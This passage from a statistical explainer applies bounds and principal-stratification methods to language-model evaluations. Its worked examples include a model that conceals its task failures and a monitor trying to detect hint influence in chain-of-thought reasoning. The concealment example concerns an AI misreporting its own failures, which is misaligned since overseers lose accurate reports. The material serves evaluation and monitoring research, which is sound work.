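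When the two arms' failure rates are far apart, the range can be almost useless. In the thousand-task example, 500 tasks fail in the control arm, with 220 failures concealed, and 200 fail under the intervention, with 160 concealed. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 always-failing tasks could be concealed failures in the control arm, so the bounds on the survivor effect are −20 and +80 percentage points, although its true value is zero.

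### Without monotonicity

If safety training can also make the model answer questions it used to decline, some of the 575 later answers may be to those questions. The always-selected group would then be smaller than 575 by an unknown amount. As with paired runs of a sampled model, the sets of questions answered before and after training are certain to overlap only if the two selection rates add up to more than 100%.

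Without monotonicity, the Korean model's totals put no limit on the survivor effect. The model answered 19.9% of the questions before training and 7.1% after it. These rates add up to much less than 100%, so the two sets of answered questions could have almost nothing in common. They might share only 40 questions, all with stereotyped answers before training and counter-stereotyped answers after it, for an effect of −100 points. They might instead share 223 questions that all changed in the other direction, for an effect of +100.

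A reader can also ask how many violations it would take to change the conclusion. For each number of newly answered questions, the calculation trims both arms:

| Newly answered questions, at most | Always-selected questions, at least | Range for the survivor effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 575 | −7.0 to +31.8 |
| 11 | 564 | −7.1 to +34.4 |
| 100 | 475 | −8.4 to +46.9 |
| 288 | 287 | −13.9 to +77.7 |
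| 535 | 40 | −100 to +100 |

Han's paired data contain 11 newly answered questions, so assuming none would have done little harm here.

When the selecting event is common, each arm's totals can usefully bound the survivor effect even without assuming monotonicity. Suppose 90% of tasks fail in the control arm and 80% fail under the intervention, and the model conceals half the failures in each arm. At least 90 + 80 − 100 = 70% of tasks must fail in both arms, so the survivor effect is between −21 and +21 percentage points. Assuming monotonicity narrows the range to −6 to +6 points.

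Freiman and Small (2014), in *Large Sample Bounds on the Survivor Average Causal Effect*, expect the survival rates in the two arms to total less than 100% only rarely, because most participants survive in most trials. This expectation does not carry over to language models, because the selecting event is often uncommon. The two models at the extremes of Young's hint test followed hints in 20% and 45% of runs.

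### When monotonicity is believable

According to Lee, monotonicity is equivalent to a threshold model of selection. In each arm, an item is selected if its score passes a threshold, and the intervention moves either every item towards selection or every item away from it. Lee admits that Job Corps might not work this way. Its job search help could get some people into work while persuading others to go back to school, and evaluators cannot check this because they observe only one outcome per person.

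For prompts, the assumption is most plausible when the added text pushes in one direction and does nothing else. An instruction to answer only when certain should rarely make a model answer something it would otherwise have declined. Changes to wording or layout have no such direction, as Han's test of option order shows. The safety-trained model declined 92.6% of questions when the "unknown" option came first, 95.4% when it came second, and 95.2% when it came third. If moving that option out of first place could only turn answers into declines, at most 2.8 + 2.6 = 5.4% of questions could have changed between answering and declining. But 7.8% changed, so the move must have made the model answer some questions it had declined.

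Safety training was close to monotonic, but the earlier training in response style was not. The original model answered 1,513 questions and the style-trained model 1,620, and the Jaccard index of 0.860 implies that about 1,449 of these were the same. Style training therefore added about 171 questions to the answered set and removed about 64, for a net gain of only 107.

When the answer rates are close, the range is narrow mostly because of the assumption that training never stops the model answering, and a modest number of violations can widen it a lot. A reader who made this assumption about style training would trim only 107 of the 1,620 later answers and get a range of −0.9 to +6.1 points for its effect on stereotyping. Allowing for the 64 questions that the model stopped answering after style training more than doubles the width of the range, to −5.4 to +10.8 points.

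The direction of the effect can also change between repeats of the same training. Han trained three versions of the model on short answers that kept their hedges and clarifying questions, changing only the random seed. Compared with the original model, the share of questions answered changed by −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points. Because even the average effect changes sign between seeds, it would be hard to argue that this kind of training moves every question in the same direction.

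Monotonicity is least believable for ablations inside the network. A component usually contributes to many behaviours, so there is no obvious reason why removing it should only cause failures or only prevent them. Han cites a study by Hua and colleagues in which a related change, lowering the precision of a model's weights, switched up to 21% of answers between biased and unbiased but left the overall bias score the same. Because the totals did not change, trimming under monotonicity would have removed nothing.

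Random sampling can also violate monotonicity, even when the intervention helps. If an item fails in 60% of control runs and 40% of intervention runs, then with independent seeds 16% of run pairs fail only under the intervention. If the intervention raises no item's failure rate, the runs can always be coupled so that no individual run gets worse, and the trimming range is valid for the survivor effect under that coupling. But it may not contain the survivor effect for independent seeds.

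Published totals sometimes allow a partial check of monotonicity. Imai points out that if an intervention can only reduce selection, the selection rate cannot be higher under it. Results for separate categories of question give a stricter check, since a rise in one category and a fall in another would refute monotonicity across all questions. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, allows for this by requiring only that the direction be the same for everyone with the same covariates, which are characteristics measured before the intervention. Semenova found that the assumption of a single direction for everyone fails for Job Corps itself. When the direction was allowed to differ between groups, the estimated effect on wages at week 90 was 4.0% to 4.6%, so Lee's conclusion changed little.

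Lee suggests another check for arms with equal selection rates. Under monotonicity, the same kinds of item must then be selected in both arms, so characteristics such as task length should have the same distribution in each selected group. A clear difference refutes monotonicity, but a match is weaker evidence for it, because the items selected only in one arm may resemble those selected only in the other.

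### Narrowing the range

An assumption about the always-selected items can narrow the range. Zhang and Rubin considered assuming that patients who would survive under either treatment are at least as healthy, on average, as those who would survive under only one. For the Korean test, the equivalent is that questions the model kept answering had at least as high a stereotyped share before training as the ones it stopped answering. The earlier share for the questions it kept answering is then at least the overall 86.2%, so the survivor effect is between −7.0 and +6.8 points, with the conditional comparison as the upper end. The paired data support this assumption, with shares of 93.4% and 82.4%, but a reader with only totals would have to argue for it. In the thousand-task example, the assumption is that concealment is more common in stubborn failures than in fixable ones, which is true in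 the original version but not when the rates are swapped.

Covariates can narrow the range without a ranking assumption. The researcher divides the items into groups, trims within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its number of always-selected items. In the thousand-task example, suppose a paper reports separate totals for tasks labelled hard or moderate in advance, and that 10% of the labels are wrong.

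| Label | Control failures (concealed) | Intervention failures (concealed) | Concealed share in control among always-failing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 210 (150) | 180 (144) | 66.7% to 83.3% |
| Moderate | 290 (70) | 20 (16) | 0% to 100% |

The 20 always-failing tasks labelled moderate could have any share, but they count for only a tenth of the total. The overall control share is between 60% and 85%, and the share under the intervention is 80%, so the survivor effect is between −5 and +20 points, compared with −20 and +80 without the labels. If every label were right, the range would shrink to zero, because the same number of hard tasks fails in both arms.

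Semenova shows that, in a simple model, the width of the range is proportional to the variation in the feature that the covariates leave unexplained. Covariates also narrow the range if the fraction to trim differs greatly between groups, as with the labels above. Semenova therefore recommends choosing covariates by how well they predict new data. For a language model, a previous run of the unmodified model on the same items may be the best available predictor.

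Weak covariates barely narrow the range. Freiman and Small reanalysed a job training experiment with 722 men, in which the feature was the logarithm of income and the selecting event was having a job. Under monotonicity, the range was −0.15 to 0.26, and dividing the men by whether they had a high school diploma changed it to −0.16 to 0.24. Without monotonicity, the range was −1.16 to 1.15, and dividing the men by marital status widened it slightly, to −1.25 to 1.23. The version with covariates also made a weaker assumption about how the experimenters assigned the men, which can widen a range. Adding covariates until the range is narrow enough is also impractical, because each group needs selected items in both arms.

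Some ablations have more than two levels, such as a hint given at several strengths. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (Lee and Liu, 2024) extends the method to these ablations and uses machine learning to handle many covariates.

### A confidence interval for the range

Both ends of the range are estimates, although the calculations so far treat the counts as exact. Lee identifies three sources of error at the trimmed end: the outcomes that remain after trimming, the cut-off value, and the fraction to trim. The last is easy to forget because it looks like a fixed setting.

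The standard error of the upper end of the Korean range is about 3.2 points if the questions are independent and the arms are separate samples. Treating the 35.5% as exact would give 2.6. The standard error of the lower end is about 1.1 points. Extending the range by 1.96 standard errors at each end gives an interval from −9 to +38 points, which should contain the whole true range in at least 95% of repeated studies.

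The interval can be slightly narrower if it only has to contain the true effect. Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 that when the range is wide compared with its standard errors, 1.645 can replace 1.96, because the true effect cannot be near both ends at once. This makes little difference for the Korean test.

A researcher with item-level data can use a bootstrap instead, resampling whole templates as in Han's study. Each draw has to include the items an arm did not select, so that the selection rates, the fraction to trim, and both ends of the range vary from draw to draw. The interval then runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

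A reader who has only the totals cannot account for shared templates, so the interval of −9 to +38 is probably too narrow. More questions of the same kind would shrink the standard errors but would not narrow the 39-point gap between −7.0 and +31.8, which comes from not knowing which questions the arms share.

### Outcomes the intervention caused

Some evaluations concern a different principal stratum, the runs selected only under the intervention. For example, an evaluation may test whether a monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning that a hint made it choose an answer. The monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and flags it if the hint seems to have influenced the answer. The difficulty is that some runs with the hint would have reached the same answer without it.

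Fu and colleagues used only observable rates to derive bounds on r, the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of runs that give the hinted answer without and with the hint, where p₁ > p₀. Let t be the share of hinted answers in the intervention arm that the monitor flags.

Suppose p₀ is 0.3, p₁ is 0.6 and t is 0.6. Out of 100 runs with the hint, 60 give the hinted answer and the monitor flags 36 of them. At most 30 of the 60 would have given that answer without the hint, so the hint caused at least 30. Suppose it caused exactly 30. If the monitor flagged all of those, r is 1. If it instead flagged all 30 answers that would have occurred anyway, only 6 of the 30 caused answers were flagged, so r is 0.2.

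In general, the hint caused at least a fraction R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the hinted answers, and

max(0, (t + R − 1) / R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, t / R).

This is the trimming formula again, with R as the fraction to keep. Unlike the range for the survivor effect, it does not need monotonicity. If the hint also prevents some hinted answers, fewer of the observed ones would have happened anyway and more than R are caused. The monitor's success rate among a larger part of the 60 answers has tighter limits, so the formula remains valid. For the same reason, it holds under any coupling of the runs. (It does require everything except the hint, including the monitor, to be the same in both arms.)

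The base rate p₀ largely determines how useful the limits are. With p₁ and t both still 0.6:

| Hinted answer without the hint (p₀) | R | Range for r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | exactly 0.60 |

When neither end of the interval reaches 0 or 1, its width is p₀/(p₁ − p₀). A researcher can keep the interval narrow by choosing hints towards answers the model would almost never give without a hint.

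OpenAI's 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced the upper limit as a score and combines it with specificity, a measure of how rarely the monitor raises a false alarm. OpenAI plans to report results from these evaluations in future model cards, according to *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*.

A score that is an upper limit can be much higher than the monitor's real performance. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) use such a score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, with four runs per question in each arm. In some of their tasks, the hint is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. Suppose a model gets a question right in three of four runs without the guess and in all four with it. R is then 0.25. If the monitor flags one of the four correct answers, the question gets a perfect score of 1, but the lower limit is 0 because the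 model may have reached the flagged answer without the guess.

Fu and colleagues report both limits, each multiplied by specificity in the intervention arm. In one test, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on its own responses, guided by a frozen copy that had extra information about the hints. On logic questions with a suggested answer, the upper-limit score rose by 12.45 points and the lower-limit score fell by 6.22, so reporting only the established score would have suggested a clear improvement.

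A fall in R is one way this could happen. If the monitor flags 60% of hinted answers before and after training, but R falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the upper limit rises from 0.67 to 0.86 and the lower limit falls from 0.56 to 0.43. For a single question with unchanged specificity, the upper limit can rise while the lower limit falls only if R falls, meaning that the answer has become less dependent on the hint. When the hint is the correct answer, a model that only got better at logic could therefore have a higher upper limit without becoming more open about hints.

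The results agree more closely when averaged over all 12 tasks. Across the paper's 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, the upper-limit score rose in all 27 and the lower-limit score rose in 26. Fu and colleagues describe this as an improvement in measured monitorability, but warn that it does not establish a rise in r, because the true value can fall even when both limits rise if the old and new ranges overlap.

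A stricter test is whether the lower-limit score after training exceeds the upper-limit score before it. By the paper's figures, it does in 14 of the 27 combinations. For example, the range for Mistral Small 3.2 with reinforcement learning and the monitor GPT-OSS-120B moved from 36.6–45.8 to 61.6–76.3. If the rates were exact, the product of r and specificity must have risen in those 14 cases but might not have changed in the other 13.

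The rates are estimates, since Fu and colleagues ran each question eight times per arm. They also kept only questions where the estimated p₁ exceeded the estimated p₀ both before and after training. Like other filters on an estimated effect, this tends to exaggerate R, which makes the range for r look too narrow. The comparison is safest where the gap between the old and new ranges is large, but for Mistral with self-distillation and the same monitor, the new lower-limit score exceeded the old upper-limit score by only 0.08 points.

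## Point estimates and the assumptions they need

To get a single number instead of a range, a researcher has to assume something about how the always-selected items differ from the rest. Medical statisticians developed most of the methods for this, because they see each patient under only one treatment. A language model researcher has the same problem if a company randomly assigned each user's request to one of two prompts, or if the developer has withdrawn one of the models.

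### Principal scores

An item's principal score is the probability that it belongs to a given stratum, judged from its baseline covariates. Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, use these scores to reweight the selected units. If the intervention can only prevent failures (monotonicity), the method has three steps:

1. In each arm, estimate how the failure rate depends on the covariates X. Call the two rates p₀(X) and p₁(X), and the overall rates p₀ and p₁.
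2. Give each control failure the weight w(X) = [p₁(X) / p₀(X)] / (p₁ / p₀).
3. Subtract the weighted average of the feature among control failures from its plain average among intervention failures.

In symbols,

survivor effect = E[Y | intervention, S = 1] − E[w(X)Y | control, S = 1].

The ratio p₁(X)/p₀(X) is the probability that a control failure with covariates X would also have occurred under the intervention. Failures that the intervention would probably have prevented therefore receive little weight.

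With the earlier difficulty labels for the thousand tasks, one in ten of them wrong, the weights are:

| Label | Control failures | Concealed in control | Also fail under intervention | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 210 | 150 (71.4%) | 180 (85.7%) | 2.14 |
| Moderate | 290 | 70 (24.1%) | 20 (6.9%) | 0.17 |

After weighting, hard tasks make up 90% of the control failures, as they do under the intervention. The weighted concealment rate in control is 0.9 × 71.4 + 0.1 × 24.1 = 66.7%. The rate under the intervention is 80%, so the estimated effect is +13.3 points. The true effect is zero, so this estimate is still biased, though much less than the +36 points from comparing all failures.

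The remaining error comes from principal ignorability, the assumption that among items with the same covariates, the stratum is unrelated to the feature. Among control failures labelled moderate, the model conceals 80% of the always-failing ones and 20% of the others, so the assumption is false. The estimate depends heavily on label accuracy. It would be +7.1 points if 5% of labels were wrong instead of 10%, and +23.4 points if 20% were wrong.

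Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016), in *Principal Score Methods*, argue that versions of this assumption are quite strong in practice. They also find that weighting units by their scores generally works better than sorting them into groups. Sorting would treat a task with a 55% chance of always failing much like one with a 95% chance.

To check the weights, Ding and Lu suggest comparing the weighted control failures with the intervention failures on every baseline covariate, such as average task length. If the two groups differ, the model of the failure rates needs more detail. Researchers can do this before looking at the concealment data, so they aren't tempted to choose the weights that give the most interesting result. But passing the check is no evidence that the groups match on unmeasured traits.

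### Which covariates are legitimate

A covariate is safe if its value would be the same whichever arm the item ran in. The item's text, length, topic and source all qualify. So do a difficulty rating by someone who saw only the text and a failure rate from runs outside the analysis, even if those runs used the intervention.

Any variable measured from the analysed runs is post-treatment and therefore unsafe, however well it predicts failure. This includes step count, response length, the model's stated confidence and tool error count. A judge's difficulty rating is also unsafe if the judge read the transcript, because a long series of failed attempts makes a task look hard.

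The most direct test of principal ignorability is to run a random sample of tasks in both arms, where that is still possible, and compare concealment in the control arm between always-failing and repaired tasks with the same label. In a sample of 500 tasks from the example, about 10 always-failing tasks would have the moderate label, 8 of them concealed, as would about 135 repaired tasks, 27 of them concealed. That difference is enough to reject the assumption, and the same sample gives a direct estimate of the survivor effect.

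### A simulation study

Von Felten, Vanetta and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs*, tested an estimator that does not need monotonicity, which Hayden and colleagues proposed in 2005. It weights the selected units in both arms, giving each one its predicted chance of selection in the other arm:

estimate = Σ p̂₀(X)Y / Σ p̂₀(X) − Σ p̂₁(X)Y / Σ p̂₁(X).

The first two sums cover the selected intervention units, and the last two cover the selected control units. Instead of monotonicity, the method assumes that, among units with the same covariates, selection in one arm is unrelated to selection in the other. It also assumes that, among those of these units selected in one arm, the feature in that arm is unrelated to selection in the other.

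The researchers modelled their simulations on a trial of the hormone erythropoietin in very premature infants with bleeding in the brain. The feature was a score for cognitive development at age two. There were nine scenarios, which combined three effects on the score (up 5 points, down 5 points or no change) with three effects on the odds of survival (doubled, halved or no change). Each scenario had 1,300 simulated trials of 500 infants, and about 84% of the infants survived. The simulation generated every infant's results under both treatments, so the researchers knew the true survivor effect.

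The table gives the average bias in points on the cognitive score.

| Treatment's effect on survival | Plain comparison of survivors | Weighted, all covariates | Weighted, no head circumference | Weighted, no gestational age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | −0.52 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Lowers it | 0.64 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Weighting removed nearly all the bias when the model included every covariate that affected survival. Leaving out head circumference hardly mattered, but leaving out gestational age, a much stronger predictor of survival, brought back a little under half the bias.

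Von Felten and colleagues also tried multiple imputation, which fills in the missing scores with predictions from the covariates. It did about as well, although it estimates a different effect, the one that would hold if no infant died. The simulated treatment changed every infant's score by the same amount, so the two effects were bound to be similar. They could differ widely for a prompt that changes concealment only on easy tasks.

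Von Felten and colleagues advise against comparing only survivors unless the researcher can virtually rule out that the treatment affects survival. They recommend collecting covariates that strongly predict survival, testing how far the result depends on the assumptions, and reporting deaths in each arm alongside the survivor effect. A language model study should likewise always report its selection rates.

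Their finding that some violation of the assumptions may be acceptable in practice is harder to apply to language models. Between 69% and 78% of the simulated infants would have survived under either treatment, so there was little selection to correct. In Han's test, the model answered only 7% of the questions both before and after safety training, so a missing covariate could bias the estimate much more.

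The assumptions can be more believable for language models than for patients. Von Felten and colleagues cite an objection by Vansteelandt and Van Lancker that the first assumption is false when the treatment has no effect. A patient whom neither drug affects will survive on both or die on both, so survival on one predicts survival on the other. But once a researcher knows an item's failure rates, the outcome of one run on that item doesn't help predict the outcome of another run with an independent seed. With good estimates of those rates as covariates, the method becomes the item-by-item comparison with weights proportional to p₀ × p₁. A two-level difficulty label is too crude, because tasks with the same label still have different failure rates.

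### Substitution variables

The same imperfect label can yield a correct estimate under a different assumption. Wang, Zhou and Richardson (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, use a baseline variable they call a substitution variable. It is related to the stratum but has no further relation to the feature among units with the same stratum and other covariates. It works like an instrumental variable, which economists use to separate a cause from its confounders.

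In the example, let a be the share of always-failing tasks that the model conceals in control, and b the share for tasks that fail only in control. If the label has no relation to concealment within each stratum, then

hard: 0.714 = 0.857a + 0.143b

moderate: 0.241 = 0.069a + 0.931b.

The solution is a = 80% and b = 20%. Concealment under the intervention is also 80%, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

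Principal scores assume that concealment does not depend on the stratum among tasks with the same label, while this method assumes that it does not depend on the label among tasks in the same stratum. Both assumptions fit the control counts perfectly, so those counts cannot distinguish between them. Under monotonicity, every task that fails in the intervention arm is always-failing. Concealment in that arm is 80% under both labels, which supports this method's assumption, although concealment could still depend on the label in control.

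A small violation can greatly distort the estimate if the label is weak. Suppose concealment is 10 points higher for tasks labelled hard than for others in the same stratum, with the averages of 80% and 20% unchanged. With the good label, the estimate of a rises only to 82.8%. If the label instead marked 60% of always-failing tasks and 50% of the repaired ones, the same violation would give an estimate of 141.5%. The researcher would know something was wrong because that value is impossible, but a slightly smaller violation might give a wrong estimate that is believable.

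Wang and colleagues also offer a version that lets the variable affect the feature directly, as long as the effect is the same in every stratum and arm. The 10-point difference would then be visible among the intervention failures. Subtracting it from the control rate for hard tasks before solving the equations gives the correct answer again.

Wang and colleagues applied both versions to the prostate cancer trial that Stensrud and colleagues studied, using quality of life at the start as the substitution variable. An earlier method that ignored other covariates had estimated a benefit of 7.0 points from docetaxel with estramustine (95% interval 1.8 to 13.6). After adjusting for age, race, prognosis, bone pain and physical condition, the first version gave 3.1 points (−15.2 to 22.6) and the second gave 2.7 (−4.0 to 10.8). Because the first version was unstable, Wang and colleagues suspected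 that monotonicity was false in this trial.

Most language model studies probably lack a good substitution variable. Task length is a poor candidate because longer tasks may be harder both to complete and to report on. Even a randomly assigned step limit is flawed, because tasks that fail under both prompts with a generous limit are harder on average than tasks that do so with a tight one. The limit is therefore related to concealment within the stratum.

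*Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (Deng, Chang and Zhou, 2021) gives a more promising kind of example, a risk factor for the side effects of chemotherapy that is unrelated to a newer drug or to the patient's life at home. For the prompt experiment, suppose the confusing line gives wrong advice about one file format. Whether a task uses that format would predict whether deleting the line repairs the task, and might be unrelated to how the model reports a failure. To find such a variable, a researcher would need to know why the line causes failures.

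### Mixture models

Another approach assumes a shape for the feature's distribution in each stratum. Suppose judges rate how clearly the model explains each failure, and the researcher assumes the ratings in each stratum follow a bell curve. The researcher then fits a mixture of two bell curves to the ratings of all control failures. According to *Weak separation in mixture models and implications for principal stratification* (2016), such mixture models are by far the most common way to estimate effects within strata, but they can give pathological estimates.

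The method cannot determine the two shares when the feature is only a yes or no. In the thousand-task example, the control arm shows only that 0.4a + 0.6b = 44%. The shares a and b could be 80% and 20%, 44% and 44%, or 20% and 60%, and all three pairs would produce the same data.

Ratings contain more information, but often not enough to show which stratum has the higher average. Suppose the two averages differ by one within-stratum standard deviation. The combined ratings of the 500 control failures would still have a single peak, and the main sign of which average is higher would be a skewness of about 0.03. Chance alone typically produces a skewness of 0.11 in a sample of that size, so identifying the higher stratum would take roughly 20,000 failures. Real ratings also often bunch near the top of the scale, and that skew could cause the software to report a false difference between strata.

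Ding and Lu also point out that the fit can fail even when the assumed shape is right. If one bell curve narrows around a single rating, its peak can grow without limit, and the software may treat this as a perfect fit.

*A Bayesian Approach for Estimating the Survivor Average Causal Effect* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2023) develops a model-based estimator for trials that randomise whole groups of patients, such as all those at one hospital. The estimator had low bias and good coverage in the paper's simulations. Repeated runs of the same item also form a group, so the method could suit sampled outputs. However, the simulations are not evidence that ratings of a language model's explanations would follow the statistical model the estimator assumes.

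### Sensitivity analysis

Since principal ignorability may be false, a researcher can assume a range of violations and show how the estimate changes. Ding and Lu use the ratio

ε = (average feature among items selected in only one arm) / (average feature among always-selected items),

where both averages come from the arm that selects more items, among items with the same covariates. A ratio of 1 is principal ignorability. If a fraction π of the selected items with given covariates are always-selected and their average feature is m, the average for the always-selected ones is

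m / [π + (1 − π)ε].

For the thousand tasks, the estimated effects in percentage points are:

| Assumed ratio ε | Without difficulty labels | With difficulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +46.2 | +18.4 |
| 1 | +36.0 | +13.3 |
| 0.75 | +28.2 | +10.2 |
| 0.5 | +17.1 | +6.3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The researcher should report that the effect disappears if the model conceals failures on always-failing tasks four times as often as on repaired ones, so that readers can judge whether that ratio is plausible. In this example, the model does conceal failures at that ratio.

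Assuming monotonicity, a reader with only Han's totals could have calculated that the apparent rise in stereotyping disappears at a ratio of 0.89. At that ratio, the stereotyped share is only about 10 points lower among the questions the model stopped answering than among those it kept answering, so the apparent rise was fragile. The paired data put the actual ratio at 0.88.

Ding and Lu treat monotonicity similarly. Adapted to Han's test, their second parameter is the number of newly answered questions divided by the number the model stopped answering. The totals are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.35, and the true value was 0.01. The researcher recalculates the principal scores and the estimate for each assumed value.

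Tan, Abberbock and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Principal Stratum Causal Effects Conditional on a Post-treatment Intermediate Response*, try to estimate the sensitivity parameter instead of varying it. In terms of the example, their model would be

log-odds that a control failure also fails under the intervention = β₀ + β₁Y + β₂x,

where Y is concealment and x is a difficulty score. Principal ignorability means that β₁ is zero. Each level of difficulty provides one equation, so three levels are enough to solve for the three unknowns. But this works only because the model assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with difficulty. If the true relation is curved, the error can end up in β₁, and a researcher would have little reason to trust that line for a difficulty score someone made up.

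The newest method describes the violation as a hidden trait. Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, ask how much more common the trait could be in one stratum than in the other (a ratio R) and by what factor it could change the feature (a ratio Q). The averages in the two strata can then differ by a factor of at most

B = R × Q / (R + Q − 1).

Without labels, B = 1 gives a single estimate of +36 points for the thousand tasks. B = 2 gives a range from +17 to +53, and B = 4 gives 0 to +64. As B grows without limit, the range approaches the trimming bounds of −20 to +80.

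They summarise the result with a "principal E-value". If B* is the smallest B at which the range includes zero, then

E-value = B* + √[B*(B* − 1)].

Here B* is 4 and the E-value is about 7.5, so a trait with equal values of R and Q would need both to be at least 7.5 to explain the effect away. Yet the effect in this example is entirely due to selection. Task difficulty changes concealment only fourfold, but it separates the two strata completely, and such an extreme R makes up for the smaller Q. Because difficulty largely determines whether a model fails, a high E-value should reassure language model researchers less than it would reassure a doctor.

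Chen and colleagues also apply the same factor B to the share of units without the feature. This second use of B needs its own justification when the feature is common. In Han's data, the stereotyped share differs by a factor of only 1.13 between the questions the model kept answering and those it stopped answering, while the counter-stereotyped shares, 6.6% and 17.6%, differ by a factor of 2.7. With B set at 1.13, the formula would exclude the true answer.

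### More than two arms

Ablation studies often remove several parts one at a time. A study with a control and four such removals has five arms. Each item can be selected or not in each arm, so there are 2⁵ = 32 principal strata.

Tong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly robust estimation and sensitivity analysis with outcomes truncated by death*, extend principal scores to any number of arms. They assume that the arms have an order, like doses of a drug, and that moving up the order can only make selection more likely. Five arms then have six strata instead of 32, because each item is described by the point in the order at which selection begins. To estimate the average feature in arm z for items selected in every arm, each selected item in that arm gets the weight

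[p_low(X) / p_z(X)] / (p_low / p_z),

where p_low is the selection rate in the arm that selects the fewest items. Principal ignorability has to hold across all the strata selected in arm z.

Tong and colleagues also combine a model of selection with a model of the feature, so that the estimate is right in large samples if either model is correct. This "double robustness" protects against one badly specified model, but not against a missing covariate that makes principal ignorability false.

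The assumed order may suit hints of increasing strength or prompts that add warnings one by one. It rarely suits ablations that remove different parts of a prompt, since deleting an example and deleting a formatting rule could each cause failures that the other would not. A researcher could then compare each removal with the control separately and run a sensitivity analysis for each comparison.

Each pair of prompts has its own always-selected tasks, so the survivor effects do not add up across pairs. Suppose 350 tasks fail under prompts A and B, and 200 of those also fail under prompt C. Moving from A to B raises concealment by 20 points on the 150 tasks that C would repair and changes nothing else. The survivor effect is then +8.6 points from A to B, zero from B to C, and zero from A to C. Ranking the three prompts by these numbers would be a mistake, because the first is an average over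 350 tasks and the other two are averages over 200.

Using only the items selected in every arm makes the effects add up, but it can leave very few items. If a task fails 60% of the time in each of five arms with independent seeds, it fails in a given pair of arms 36% of the time and in all five 8% of the time.
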